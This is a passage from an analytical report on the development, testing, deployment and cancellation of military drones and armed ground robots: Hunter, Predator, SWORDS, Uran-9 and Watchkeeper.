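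The auditors rejected claims that the project office had understated its funding needs, that accident investigators had lacked independence, and that soldiers could not operate Hunter without the contractor. Their evidence on the last claim was limited to what soldiers and instructors told them, because the fleet was grounded again. There were also some signs of progress. In October 1995 the project office put the average time between failures at 3.4 hours, close to the required 4, although repairs were taking longer than in 1992.

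### The decision to stop buying

Three accidents between 22 August and 14 September 1995 destroyed two aircraft and led to the second grounding. The project office traced two of the accidents to the servos, the small motors that move the control surfaces on the wings. On 13 October the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of the services' second-ranking officers, recommended letting the contract expire.

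Accounts differ on the council's reasons. *Options for Enhancing the Department of Defense's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Programs* (Labs and Christman 1998), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, attributes the recommendation to the crashes and to Hunter's failure to meet some performance criteria. The Department of Defense Inspector General instead recorded the argument that a planned close-range drone and the larger Predator could do Hunter's work and that the services could use the money elsewhere. The accounts are compatible, since the crashes would have mattered less if the council had seen no substitute for Hunter.

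On 31 January 1996 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition ended the purchase and moved $984.7 million to other programmes. He gave one system to the Army for training, put the rest into storage and cancelled the planned upgrades. He also cancelled a demonstration with troops, which the groundings had delayed. It was the closest thing to an operational test planned for the production version.

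GAO had issued its warnings by then, but the inspector general's audit came out in May 1996, too late to influence the decision. An Air Force review for the Navy in March 1995 had found many of the same faults, but it recommended a more realistic schedule and better coordination of the upgrades. The Pentagon spent a total of about $700 million on Hunter according to GAO, or $808 million according to the inspector general, who included a training centre.

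### Repairs, exercises and Kosovo

Labs and Christman reported that all seven systems received the reliability upgrades after all, including changes to the engine, data link and flight control, which had caused much of the earlier trouble. In 1996 and 1997 Hunters flew more than 3,000 hours with two serious mishaps, or about one per 1,500 hours, though two mishaps are too few to give a firm rate. An official in the joint drone office, which had an interest in praising the program, called Hunter "the most reliable UAV program we have". The flight record is evidence of a large improvement.

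The Army also used Hunter in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, against an experienced opposing team. According to Army officials, the team's commander worried so much about the drones that he changed his tactics and spent an extraordinary amount of time protecting his force, which made it harder to assemble for an attack. His team had no comparable drones and asked to have some in future exercises.

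Hunter's first operational deployment came in 1999, when, as Ripley and Doke reported, the United States ordered it to Europe for NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. *UAV Employment in Kosovo* (Dixon, 2000), a Naval War College paper by a naval officer, gives the fullest account of its use there. The Army sent eight Hunters to Skopje in Macedonia, and they were ready about a week after mobilisation. Their crews confirmed targets for air strikes and checked whether children were playing and washing was hanging outside in the villages, to judge whether Serbian forces were troubling the inhabitants. The mountains blocked the radio link, so the crews flew Hunters in pairs, with one relaying for the other, a function that had failed in 7 of 11 flights in 1992.

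Serbian forces adapted quickly. Some soldiers waved at the drones at first, but learned to scatter once they saw that air strikes followed. Serbian intelligence knew the launch sites in Macedonia, so air defence crews placed guns and heat-seeking missiles under the likely flight paths. Door gunners also shot at Hunters from helicopters flying alongside, until NATO fighters made this too dangerous. NATO reduced its losses by flying the drones at night.

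By Dixon's approximate count, compiled from several sources, six Hunters were lost, four to enemy fire and two to engine failure or operator error. Aviation Week's *Hunter UAV shot down over Kosovo* quotes a US defence official confirming one loss to ground fire. Six is high compared with the eight aircraft the Army first sent, but commanders accepted such losses because no aircrew were at risk.

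Hunter remained in use long after Kosovo. During the 2001 conflict in Macedonia, Ripley watched one take off from Skopje to look for rebels carrying supplies across the border. Microwaves & RF's *Hunter UAS Reaches 100,000 Combat Flight Hours* (2014) says Hunters had flown more than 100,000 hours in combat. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2015), a less authoritative source, gives a similar figure for total flight hours and says the Army retired the drone in 2015. By then the Army was flying the MQ-5B, which had heavy-fuel engines and could stay up for 23 hours, compared with 11 for the original.

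### Whether the cancellation was a mistake

This record shows that engineers could repair the faults of 1992 to 1995. The council had also expected too much of the substitutes. Outrider, a smaller drone that inherited Hunter's 200-kilometre range objective, could stay at that distance for only two hours instead of three to four. It needed two transport aircraft instead of one, and in 1998 the Pentagon declined to buy it without a new competition. The Air Force planned only 12 Predator systems, and Labs and Christman doubted that an Army division commander would get one promptly in a major war. They estimated that equipping the Army's divisions and corps with the stored Hunters would cost $750 million over 15 years, including $250 million for acquisition.

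However, Hunter never had to do what the Pentagon had planned for it. Engineers had seven systems to fix instead of 50, and the Army did not have to supply engines and trained mechanics for a fleet of 400 aircraft. Hunter also no longer had to land on ships. It faced enemy fire in Kosovo, but keeping a few drones flying from an established airfield was much easier than supporting Hunters across three services. The drones became reliable because of the repairs, and the Army could manage their remaining weaknesses because the fleet was small, but neither fact shows that the full purchase would have succeeded.

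Halting further orders was therefore reasonable on the evidence available in 1995. Cancelling the upgrades and the demonstration at the same time is harder to defend, because for a small part of the programme's cost they could have shown whether the repairs worked. Storing the aircraft instead of scrapping them kept that mistake from becoming permanent.

Official counts did not reflect Hunter's recovery. In 1997 Rodrigues tallied eight drone programmes, which had cost more than $2 billion. The Aquila, the Medium Range drone and Hunter had been terminated, and only Pioneer was in regular service. Outrider, Global Hawk and DarkStar were still in development, and Predator was moving into low-rate production. The tally records purchases fairly but is a poor guide to usefulness, because it lists Hunter as a failure while the Army was flying it and Pioneer as fielded although it never met its requirements.

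### Predator and the case for trying before buying

Unlike Hunter, Predator was tested before the Pentagon formally approved production in August 1997. The drone's design came from the existing Gnat 750, and prototypes flew over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996. The demonstration cost $128 million, less than the seven Hunter systems alone had cost. During the demonstration, ice formed on the wings and the cameras could not see through cloud, so the contractor added a de-icing system and a radar.

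The Pentagon had adopted this approach in 1994. A project starts with mature technology, users judge a prototype in the field, and the Pentagon decides only afterwards whether to buy. In August 1999 Rodrigues concluded that the approach gave the Pentagon better information for its decisions than the formal process used for earlier drones, and that it matched the practice of leading commercial firms. The approach also made it easier to cancel projects. DarkStar, a stealthy drone, crashed on its second flight, and its projected price rose to $13.7 million, above the $10 million limit. The Pentagon ended the project in January 1999 without ordering any production aircraft.

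A demonstration can leave out much of what an operational test covers. Joseph and Schmidt (1998), in *The Department of Defense's Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations*, noted that Predator went to Bosnia without repair manuals, a list of spare parts or data on its basic reliability. Auditors had criticised the same kinds of gaps in Hunter. The Predators the Air Force later bought also differed significantly from the ones it had tried.

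Continued flying did produce reliability data. *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, a 1998 assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), found that weather had affected nearly half the missions assigned between March 1996 and December 1997. Excluding those, Predator completed 74 percent of its missions without a system failure forcing it to stop, but the missions averaged only 10.9 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time between failures that affect the mission. With the office's estimate of 36 hours for *T*, the formula gives 74 percent for 10.9 hours but just under 50 percent for the 25-hour missions the Air Force required.

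Bosnia was also a weak test of whether Predator could survive air defences. The drone spent much of its time there helping NATO enforce a ceasefire, and enemy fire caused only one reported loss. A year after the Pentagon approved production, DOT&E reported that testers were still modelling Predator's survivability and preparing to fly it against representative threats.

By Dixon's approximate count, NATO lost three Predators over Kosovo to enemy fire and a fourth to an unknown cause. Garamone (1999) reported in *Predator Demonstrates Worth Over Kosovo* that NATO and Air Force officials still called the drone one of the "stars" of the campaign. According to Dixon, Serbian air defence forces had learned many lessons from the earlier trial, when NATO flew drones over Bosnia, and a museum in Belgrade displayed the remains of a Predator shot down over Bosnia in 1995.

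## Armed ground robots in Iraq and Syria: SWORDS and Uran-9

In the 2000s and 2010s, armies had less success with armed ground robots than with aerial drones. The US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq in 2007 and never fired them in combat. Russia tried the much heavier Uran-9 in Syria, where operators could not keep control of it among houses. Electrical faults and lost trust stopped SWORDS, while the Uran-9 suffered from a weak radio link and poor engineering. As far as the public record shows, neither robot failed because an enemy had adapted to it.

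### A machine gun on a bomb-disposal robot

SWORDS, short for Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System, was a tracked robot about three feet high with a machine gun on top. The Massachusetts company Foster-Miller and Army engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey developed it from the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot that American forces had used since 2000. The January 2005 Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* put the cost of the conversion at about $2 million and the price of each robot at $200,000.

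The operator steered with two joysticks from up to half a mile away, watching pictures from the robot's four cameras. The robot moved at up to 4 miles per hour and ran for one to four hours on a battery charge. It had almost no autonomy, since the operator picked each target and pressed a button to fire.

The Army tested SWORDS for about a year at Picatinny and at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The testers wanted to be sure it would not malfunction and could withstand radio jammers and other countermeasures. The Army does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear how strong the jamming was or how far the robot stood from its operator.

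Officials publicised the accuracy of SWORDS. A technology manager at Picatinny said that a rocket launcher mounted on one of the robots had hit the bull's-eye with all 70 of its shots. That result makes a true miss rate above about 5 percent unlikely under the same conditions. But it did not measure how often the robot might move without a command, which turned out to matter more.

The Army planned to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq in March or April 2005, but none went that spring. A 2008 essay in the online magazine Strange Horizons gathered possible reasons from earlier press interviews. During development, transmission problems had sometimes caused the robot to ignore a command or obey it up to eight seconds late, long enough to travel 14 metres at top speed.

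Engineers changed the robot so that it ignored any delayed command, and added a switch to shut it down completely. The first change prevented dangerous late movements, but a robot with a poor radio link would often not respond at all. SWORDS passed an Army safety check in 2006.

### Three robots behind sandbags

*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper by an Army officer, reports that three SWORDS robots went to Iraq in June 2007. The Army said its 3rd Infantry Division had used them for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired their guns in combat. It added that "some technical issues still remain" and that SWORDS had no current funding.

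In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, who managed the Army's ground combat programmes, told a conference in Pittsburgh that the SWORDS gun had moved without a command but had never fired by itself. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) presented his remarks as a story about a mutiny by "rebellious machine warriors", although Fahey had described a malfunction and the robots had no software that could choose a target.

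Gizmodo reported in *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* that Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. Stew Magnuson of National Defense magazine gave a less reassuring account in two articles, *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* in 2008 and *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* almost a decade after the deployment. The table compares the accounts.

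| | Fahey, for the Army | Foster-Miller | Magnuson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved | The turret, without a command | Robots in three incidents: a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor failure | The chassis, at a demonstration for senior officers |
| When | Not specified | During development, before the safety check | Shortly before deployment |
| Situation in Iraq | "Still deployed" | Not withdrawn | Fixed in place behind sandbags |
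| Further purchases | The Army would expand its use of similar robots | The Army had never planned to buy more than three | The Army wanted 80 more but never funded them |

Many of these claims are compatible. The company was right that the Army had not withdrawn the robots, but they served in Iraq as stationary guns. Its statement about purchases is harder to believe, because the Army had announced plans for 18 robots and later authorised 80 more.

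The main disagreement is about when the faults occurred. Foster-Miller said it had fixed the wiring and soldering faults and that all three incidents happened before the safety check. If Magnuson's later account is correct, a robot moved by itself after that check, so the repairs had not solved the problem. Neither the Army nor the company appears to have published test logs that would settle this.

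It is also unclear who immobilised the robots. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, said in 2008 that safety concerns made senior Army leaders uncomfortable with sending them on combat missions. Magnuson later attributed the order to the battlefield commander. Quinn complained that if the robot had to stay in one place, the Army might as well put the gun on a tripod.

### Losing trust without an accident

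Fahey said that after SWORDS made uncommanded movements, "everybody lost confidence in it". Nobody had been hurt and a loose wire is easy to repair, but soldiers would have to walk beside a loaded machine gun without knowing whether another wire would come loose. The Army had developed SWORDS in response to an urgent request from the field, and Fahey acknowledged that this had left too little time for thorough engineering.

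He also warned that one serious accident might keep the Army from fielding any armed robots for 10 or 20 years. On that view, it could be reasonable to stop even if an accident was unlikely, because each patrol offered a small benefit and risked a very large loss.

The Army could not regain confidence in the robots without using them. To be 95 percent sure that uncommanded movements happened less than once in 1,000 hours, it would have needed about 3,000 hours of realistic driving without an incident. This follows from the constant-rate formula applied to Predator's missions, because e^(−3) is about 5 percent. Split among three robots, that is at least 250 full battery charges each.

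Time spent behind sandbags did not add to that total. Quinn described a similar trap in training, where the Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. The Hunter drone had escaped this trap because the Army kept flying it after the repairs.

Magnuson reported that the Army's acquisition office never asked for money to buy the 80 robots. At the 2005 price they would have cost about $16 million, a small sum for the Army, so cost was probably not the main obstacle. SWORDS seems to have ended without a formal cancellation.

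The US military still accepted the same chassis, the Talon, without a gun. Shay counted at least 6,000 ground robots sent to Iraq and Afghanistan by the US military, most of them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and named the Talon as one of the two popular models. If an unarmed Talon lurched, it might spoil a job or set off a bomb, but its operator was normally at a distance and it could not shoot anyone.

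Shay noted that the Army had never publicly explained exactly what happened, and allowed that policy concerns, as well as technical faults, might have contributed to its caution. She thought the decision wise in either case. She believed armed ground robots made violations of the laws of war more likely, because soldiers in Iraq already found it very hard to tell fighters from civilians.

No one learned how SWORDS would have fared against an enemy who had studied it, either. *Gun-toting robots*, another National Defense article, relayed critics' suggestions that a child with a baseball bat could defeat it, or that insurgents could throw a blanket over it or drive off with it in a truck. StrategyPage's *Syrian Reality Defeats Russian Robotank* (2019) says the Army discovered some of these tricks in Iraq. That is doubtful, since the robots never patrolled, and the article also gives the wrong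 year for their deployment.

Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ, built a successor called MAARS with a heavier machine gun and grenade launchers. At a demonstration at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2010, it moved through a mock village and fired as intended. Yet almost a decade after SWORDS went to Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the American inventory and no established Army or Marine Corps programme to buy them. Fahey had feared that an accident would cause a delay this long, but there had been no accident.

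### Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is closer to a small tank. It weighs 12 tons and carries a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun, four anti-tank missiles and rockets with incendiary or blast warheads. Its operators control it from an armoured truck. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gave the intended control range as 3 kilometres, or 6 for a team of several vehicles. The Uran-9 relied on its operators to steer and fire, although *From Hype to Humiliation* (Kohanets) mentions a limited ability to act if the vehicle loses the signal. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) cites Russian analysts who wrote in 2019 that only a human could decide to open fire.

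Russia revealed the Uran-9 in 2016 and then sent it to Syria for a combat trial, but reports disagree about when. StrategyPage says two vehicles went in 2016, while Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) says May 2017. Keller (2018), in *Russia’s Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, dates the official confirmation to March 2018, while The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* dates it to May.

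The results came from inside the Russian defence ministry. Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at its 3rd Central Research Institute, presented them at a conference at a naval academy in St Petersburg in April 2018. His findings reached English-speaking readers mainly through Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* and Bendett's analysis, which agree on the main figures:

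- In settlements with low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle at an average of only 300 to 500 metres.
- They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The sights could identify targets no more than 2 kilometres away. An optical station meant to detect enemy observation devices failed to do so and often gave false signals.
- The cannon was slow to fire six times and failed completely once. Neither the weapons nor the sights were stabilised, so the vehicle had to stop before it could fire.
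- Rollers and suspension springs proved unreliable, and crews often had to repair the running gear in the field.

Army Recognition gives the control range as 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings. This is almost certainly a mistake, because both other accounts give figures about ten times higher and describe low buildings. Their figures are still only between a tenth and a sixth of the intended 3 kilometres. Since area grows with the square of distance, operators in one place could cover only 1 to 3 percent of the intended area.

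The figures for lost control are harder to interpret. The published accounts do not give the vehicles' operating hours, so nobody can turn the 19 losses into a rate. The losses totalled at most 197 minutes, with the two long ones accounting for up to 180. Keller pointed out that "loss of control" was undefined and probably meant that the vehicle had stopped. A vehicle that instead kept driving at its off-road speed of 15 miles per hour would travel about 400 metres in a minute.

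### How buildings and limited bandwidth break a control link

Shay explained that concrete, stone and steel severely weaken the ultra-high-frequency signals that American ground robots used, so in a city the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. A drone usually has open air between itself and its ground station, but a ground vehicle's antenna is only a few metres up, so one row of houses can block the direct path.

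The Syrian figures allow a rough estimate of how much signal power the buildings blocked. Assuming that power in the open falls with the square of distance, a receiver gets 36 times as much at 500 metres as at 3 kilometres, and 100 times as much at 300 metres. If the Uran-9's link really could reach 3 kilometres in the open, buildings that cut its range to 300–500 metres must have blocked about 97 to 99 percent of the power. The loss was perhaps greater, because power near the ground usually falls faster than this, even on open land.

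Walls also reflect signals, so several copies reach the antenna by paths of different lengths and can strengthen or cancel one another. Reception can therefore change when the vehicle moves a metre or so, which may account for some of the short interruptions.

A weak signal can also carry less data. The theoretical limit for a radio channel is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. If walls reduce *S*/*N* from 100 to 1, the limit drops from 6.7*B* to *B*, a loss of 85 percent. A steering command needs very few bits, but live video needs millions per second, so the operator may lose a usable picture while the vehicle can still receive orders.

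According to StrategyPage, the encrypted link could not carry enough data to run the sensors, the vehicle and the weapons together, especially near obstacles or other electronic devices. Commands arrived seconds late, and sometimes up to a minute. Drivers with a blurred or interrupted picture hit rubble and tree stumps that a crew on board would have avoided, which damaged the tracks and suspension. If so, the bad link caused some of the mechanical failures. StrategyPage does not identify its sources for these details, but Kohanets quotes an analysis by the British arms company BAE Systems that also mentions significant delays in firing.

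The public record does not show deliberate jamming. A jammer raises *N*, just as other nearby electronics do, so an operator could see the same symptoms in either case. Defence Blog makes clear that the "multiple interferences" Army Recognition reported in the optical station were false signals from objects in view, not jamming. Anisimov called for secure communication channels and navigation that works without satellites, which suggests that he expected jamming in future wars.

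Russian testers could have found much of what went wrong with the Uran-9 at home, because exposing its faults did not require an enemy that adapted to it. Bendett examined a video of an earlier test and saw a large field with few obstacles. The vehicle fired its machine guns while moving but its cannon only when stationary, which already showed the lack of stabilisation. A trial among the buildings of an empty village would probably have exposed the short control range as well.

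### Russia adopts the vehicle anyway

Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots would not be able to do their jobs in conventional combat for another 10 to 15 years. He suggested that until then they be used to storm fixed, well-defended positions, preferably once, with repair crews close by. He said they should always accompany other forces, because a breakdown could otherwise ruin the mission.

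The industry's account was much more favourable. In September 2018 the defence publisher Jane's quoted a source who said the vehicle had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, repeated the quotation and dismissed it outright. Jane's also reported that the manufacturer, Kalashnikov, was working to improve the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth. The trial had gone worst in these areas, so the upgrade plan makes the favourable account hard to accept.

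In January 2019, nine months after Anisimov's presentation, Kalashnikov's general director announced that the army had adopted the Uran-9 (Keller, 2019, *Russia's Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*). StrategyPage says, without giving a source, that the army had already received 22 by the time the Syrian results reached its headquarters. If that is right, the army bought the system before it knew how well it worked, as the Pentagon had done with Hunter.

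The army then moved slowly. Shephard Media's *Russia promotes Uran* reported a plan, probably from April 2021, for an experimental unit with 20 upgraded vehicles in five groups. The army did not announce when the unit would be ready, and it was still unclear how the army would use the robots.

The Uran-9 first took part in an exercise that September, at Zapad-2021. The defence ministry announced that the robot had destroyed targets 3 to 5 kilometres away, according to Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021). Those distances are from the vehicle to its targets, so they do not show how far away the operators were or whether their link to the vehicle would now hold in a town.

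Russia invaded Ukraine five months later but does not seem to have sent the Uran-9. Kohanets found no verified combat use by October 2025 and no public export contract, although Myanmar's military leaders had watched demonstrations. The Ukrainian research group StateWatch reached the same conclusion about combat use in April 2026, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. The next month, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) reported that the Uran-9 had disappeared from view. Russia does not appear to have announced that it has abandoned the vehicle.

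Russian forces turned to smaller and simpler robots instead. StateWatch confirmed at least 20 types in combat, including the Kurier, a tracked carrier that volunteers first developed. Their communication links are also unreliable. Many Russian units used Starlink satellite terminals until they lost access in February 2026 and had to return to radio, which hills and Ukrainian electronic warfare disrupt. Ukrainska Pravda, citing internal Russian documents, described several substitutes, including fibre-optic cables, chains of radio relays and small drones that escort the vehicle. In a few cases, a soldier rode on the robot and drove it.

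Armed ground robots can still be useful for guarding a fixed position. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reported that, according to Ukrainian officers, one robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it. It received maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. Quinn had mocked guard duty when the Army gave it to SWORDS, but it was worth more in Ukraine, where soldiers in the same position would probably have come under constant drone attack.

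### Why one army stopped and the other went on

The US Army abandoned SWORDS over a fault that hurt no one, while Russia adopted the Uran-9 after its own researcher had reported that it could not do its job. Different attitudes to robots may partly explain this. Allik (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, argues that Western forces want robots mainly to save soldiers' lives, whereas Russia wants them to increase its striking power and is willing to lose machines in an assault. A robot that endangers its own side therefore defeats the purpose for Western forces, while Russia may still have a use for one that sometimes stops. But Bendett lists saving soldiers' lives as one of the two main advantages that Russian officials saw in unmanned systems, so the contrast should not be overstated.

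The faults also threatened different people. SWORDS was supposed to work close to American infantry, and a gun that turned by itself could have pointed at them. When the Uran-9 lost the link to its operators, it probably stood still, hundreds of metres away from them. That could ruin an attack, but commanders could limit the harm by not making their troops depend on the robot.

Publicity may have mattered too. Russia had promoted the Uran-9 for two years as a breakthrough, and Kalashnikov stood to gain from a production order. Adoption let the ministry avoid admitting failure, and it did little harm as long as no commander had to take the vehicle into battle. The ministry has not published its reasons, so this is an inference.

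The American decision about the 80 robots was sound. Leaving the other three behind sandbags was a poorer choice, since the Army could have tested the repairs by driving the robots with unloaded guns at a training ground in the United States. Russia had good reason to keep developing the Uran-9, but much less reason to adopt it before a second trial in a built-up area. No results from such a trial appear to be public.

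## Britain's Watchkeeper drone, retired as the expected war changed

In 2005, with troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, the British government ordered 54 Watchkeeper drones to give the Army a view of the battlefield. Their British-built predecessor, the Phoenix, had failed to return so often that soldiers called it "the Bugger Off". The French company Thales adapted Watchkeeper from the Hermes 450, a drone made by the Israeli firm Elbit. Watchkeeper was unarmed but could carry a camera and a radar together, while the Hermes could carry only one at a time. Watchkeeper took off and landed by itself, and a crew up to 140 kilometres away directed it by radio.

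The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Watchkeepers* (2015) reports that ministers promised the first Watchkeeper for 2010 and the whole fleet by April 2013, for £800 million. Software faults, stricter air-safety rules and staff shortages delayed the programme, so the Army leased Hermes 450s in the meantime. The Hermes 450s flew more than 70,000 hours in Afghanistan, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Hermes 450 reaches 70,000 hours in Afghanistan*. Watchkeeper reached Afghanistan in September 2014, weeks before British troops withdrew, and three aircraft flew a total of 146 hours there.

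Watchkeeper never flew in another war. In 2020 the Army flew it for 70 hours over the English Channel to help prevent migrant crossings, bringing its total operational flying to 216 hours. Army Technology (2024) reported that the programme had cost £1.35 billion by 2023, or £25 million per aircraft. At least eight of the 54 aircraft had crashed.

Much of this record comes from poor reliability, which engineers might have fixed. But Watchkeeper was also too slow and too expensive to risk over an enemy with working air defences, which better software would not have changed.

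### Crashes and flight restrictions

The first known crash happened at West Wales Airport in October 2014. FlightGlobal reported that precautions the crew took because of the weather led the system to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The aircraft then pitched nose-down into the ground. In November 2015, another Watchkeeper twice failed to land at Boscombe Down in southern England. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the crew engaged a master override, and the aircraft hit the runway at a 35-degree angle.

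Two more Watchkeepers crashed off Wales in early 2017. In one crash, rain or ice had interfered with airspeed measurements. The Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety body, found shortcomings in the flight controls and in cold-weather operation. Janes reported that the authority's former head blamed both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for making it too complex to fly. The Army and Thales had called Watchkeeper an all-weather drone, but the authority's head rejected that description after the Boscombe Down crash, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

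The Hermes 450 had a much better safety record than Watchkeeper. Small Wars Journal's *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (2026), by the retired British intelligence officer Sergio Miller, counts nine Hermes losses in 86,000 flying hours over Iraq and Afghanistan, or one per 9,600 hours. Watchkeeper had eight losses in just under 4,000 hours, or one per 500. Its loss rate was therefore about 19 times higher, though with so few crashes the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 50. Test flights and inexperienced crews probably explain part of the gap, but the comparison still suggests that the basic aircraft was sound and that much of the trouble came from what Thales and the ministry had added.

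After the crashes, the military restricted Watchkeeper's flights in bad weather, over populated areas and in busy airspace. These limits ruled out most training in Britain, so the Army sent its crews to Ascension Island, Cyprus and, from 2022, New Mexico. At the airfield in Cyprus, Watchkeeper could fly only in a six-hour window on Monday to Thursday nights, so the crews never flew the 16 hours in the specification.

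David C, who managed the drone in service from 2020 to 2022, told Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C* that crews could not train because they could not fly, and that without trained crews the Army could not show that the drone worked. The SWORDS ground robots had faced a similar problem. He put the drone's total flying between November 2018 and November 2022 at 1,191 hours, about 5 percent of the ministry's planned maximum of 6,000 hours a year. He estimated that each flying hour cost £88,400, of which about £8,000 was for operating the aircraft. Most of the rest was fixed contract costs spread over very few flights.

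### Four dates for entering service

Official statements disagree about when Watchkeeper entered service because they refer to different events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2010 | First British flight, in the month when service was originally due to begin |
| March 2014 | Interim clearance, which let the Army start training flights in British airspace |
| November 2014 | Initial operating capability, two months after the first flights in Afghanistan |
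| November 2018 | Full operating capability |

When ministers retired Watchkeeper, they counted from 2010 and called it a 14-year-old drone. In 2026 the ministry wrote that it had been in service since 2014. The Army could not use the drone in 2010, so counting from that year makes it look as if it had reached the end of a normal service life. When the government announced its retirement, Watchkeeper had officially been fully operational for only six years, and in practice it never was.

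### What certification left out

Aviation regulators assess whether an aircraft can fly without endangering people on the ground or other aircraft. Watchkeeper weighs several hundred kilograms, and its crashes show that regulators were right to be strict. Thales claimed in 2015 that no other drone of its type had been through such rigorous testing and certification. But an aircraft can meet these safety standards and still be easy for an enemy to shoot down.

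The Army should have made survival against enemy defences a key requirement for Watchkeeper, but it did not. The statement of need called for images "across the spectrum of conflict", which would include war against another army. One of the 11 key requirements was a 95 percent chance of detecting all five stationary tanks in 4 square kilometres of open ground within eight minutes. An enemy with tanks would normally have air defences too, yet none of the 11 mentioned missiles, guns or jamming. Some of the 254 lower-ranked requirements may have covered survival.

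The ministry declared full operating capability on 30 November 2018, although it had fully accepted only one of the 11 key requirements, the sharing of images among several headquarters. It had partly accepted two and rejected eight, including tank detection. David C could not explain the decision. The ministry's definition of full operating capability may partly explain it. The definition required support for "an enduring stabilisation operation" in a limited range of conditions, which describes a long deployment like the one in Afghanistan that had ended four years earlier.

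Testing against the old requirements continued. By September 2021 the ministry had fully accepted 908 of the 1,910 detailed system requirements, or 48 percent, and had deleted or traded away another 329. It was also planning a £225 million upgrade because the hardware was obsolete and the software ran on Windows XP. David C expected the upgrade only to help the drone meet its original key requirements, which reflected what the Army had wanted in 2005.

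Meanwhile, evidence was growing that this kind of aircraft was vulnerable in contested airspace. *Replacing Watchkeeper*, a 2025 commentary by Robert Tollast of the think tank RUSI, cites a 2020 US Air Force assessment that medium-altitude, long-endurance drones could not survive there. Ukraine lost nearly all its Turkish-made TB2s early in the Russian invasion. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen without a modern air force, had shot down at least 15 American Reapers since late 2023. Israel also lost Hermes 450s over Lebanon. Some critics had argued that Britain should buy proven foreign drones instead of developing its own. That would have given the Army a more reliable aircraft sooner, but Israel's losses suggest that it would have been just as vulnerable.

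Air defences had improved, notably with an Iranian missile that loiters until it finds a target, but the threat to drones was not entirely new. American commanders believed Soviet-era missiles had brought down a Reaper in 2019, and Serbian forces had shot down Hunters and Predators twenty years earlier. The enemy Britain expected to fight had changed more than the threat from air defences. In 2015 the RUSI analyst Justin Bronk said the Army had bought Watchkeeper "with an eye to the last war".

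The requirement was reasonable in 2005, when British troops badly needed surveillance and their opponents had few ways to shoot down a drone. The best time to reconsider it was probably 2014, when the ministry reviewed the programme and the war in Afghanistan was ending. Nobody appears to have shot at Watchkeeper in its short operational life, so the argument that it could not have survived enemy fire is based on what happened to similar aircraft.

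### Retirement, followed by two more years

On 20 November 2024 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced that Watchkeeper would leave service from March 2025. In *Defence Programmes Developments*, Healey (2024) said drone technology had advanced rapidly, especially in Ukraine, and the Army needed drones for "the most challenging environments", but he did not mention Watchkeeper's crashes. Lord Coaker, another defence minister, told the House of Lords that all the military chiefs considered the system out of date.

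Cost was also a reason for retiring Watchkeeper, one of six capabilities, most of them ships and helicopters, that Healey cut to save £150 million over two years and up to £500 million over five. In *UK to scrap Watchkeeper as cost-saving measure*, Jennings presented the decision as a way to fill a gap in the defence budget. Matthew Savill of RUSI told Army Technology that accepting such modest savings as threats grew showed how tight the ministry's resources were. The ministry did not publish Watchkeeper's share of the savings.

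The Army then kept flying the drone because it had no replacement. The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025) reports that the withdrawal date moved first to March 2026 and then to March 2027. According to a later Army Technology report, the minister Luke Pollard put the cost of the two extra years at £95.7 million, almost three-quarters of the £130 million, before tax, that the ministry first budgeted for the replacement. Allison of the UK Defence Journal reported a broader figure of £115.9 million for the whole Watchkeeper budget from November 2024 to March 2027.

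Members of Parliament asked whether Britain could give the retired aircraft to Ukraine. In December 2024 the ministry was still working out its plans, according to Parallel Parliament's *Watchkeeper WK450* (2024). Pollard later ruled out a donation, saying the government preferred to send cheaper drones of comparable capability that could operate in more demanding conditions. This was sensible, since Ukraine would have needed trained crews, ground stations and spare parts to use the aircraft, and Miller counts only 11 operational at retirement. But the refusal meant Britain would not learn how Watchkeeper performed against Russian air defences and electronic warfare.

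### The AR5 and the argument over its survival

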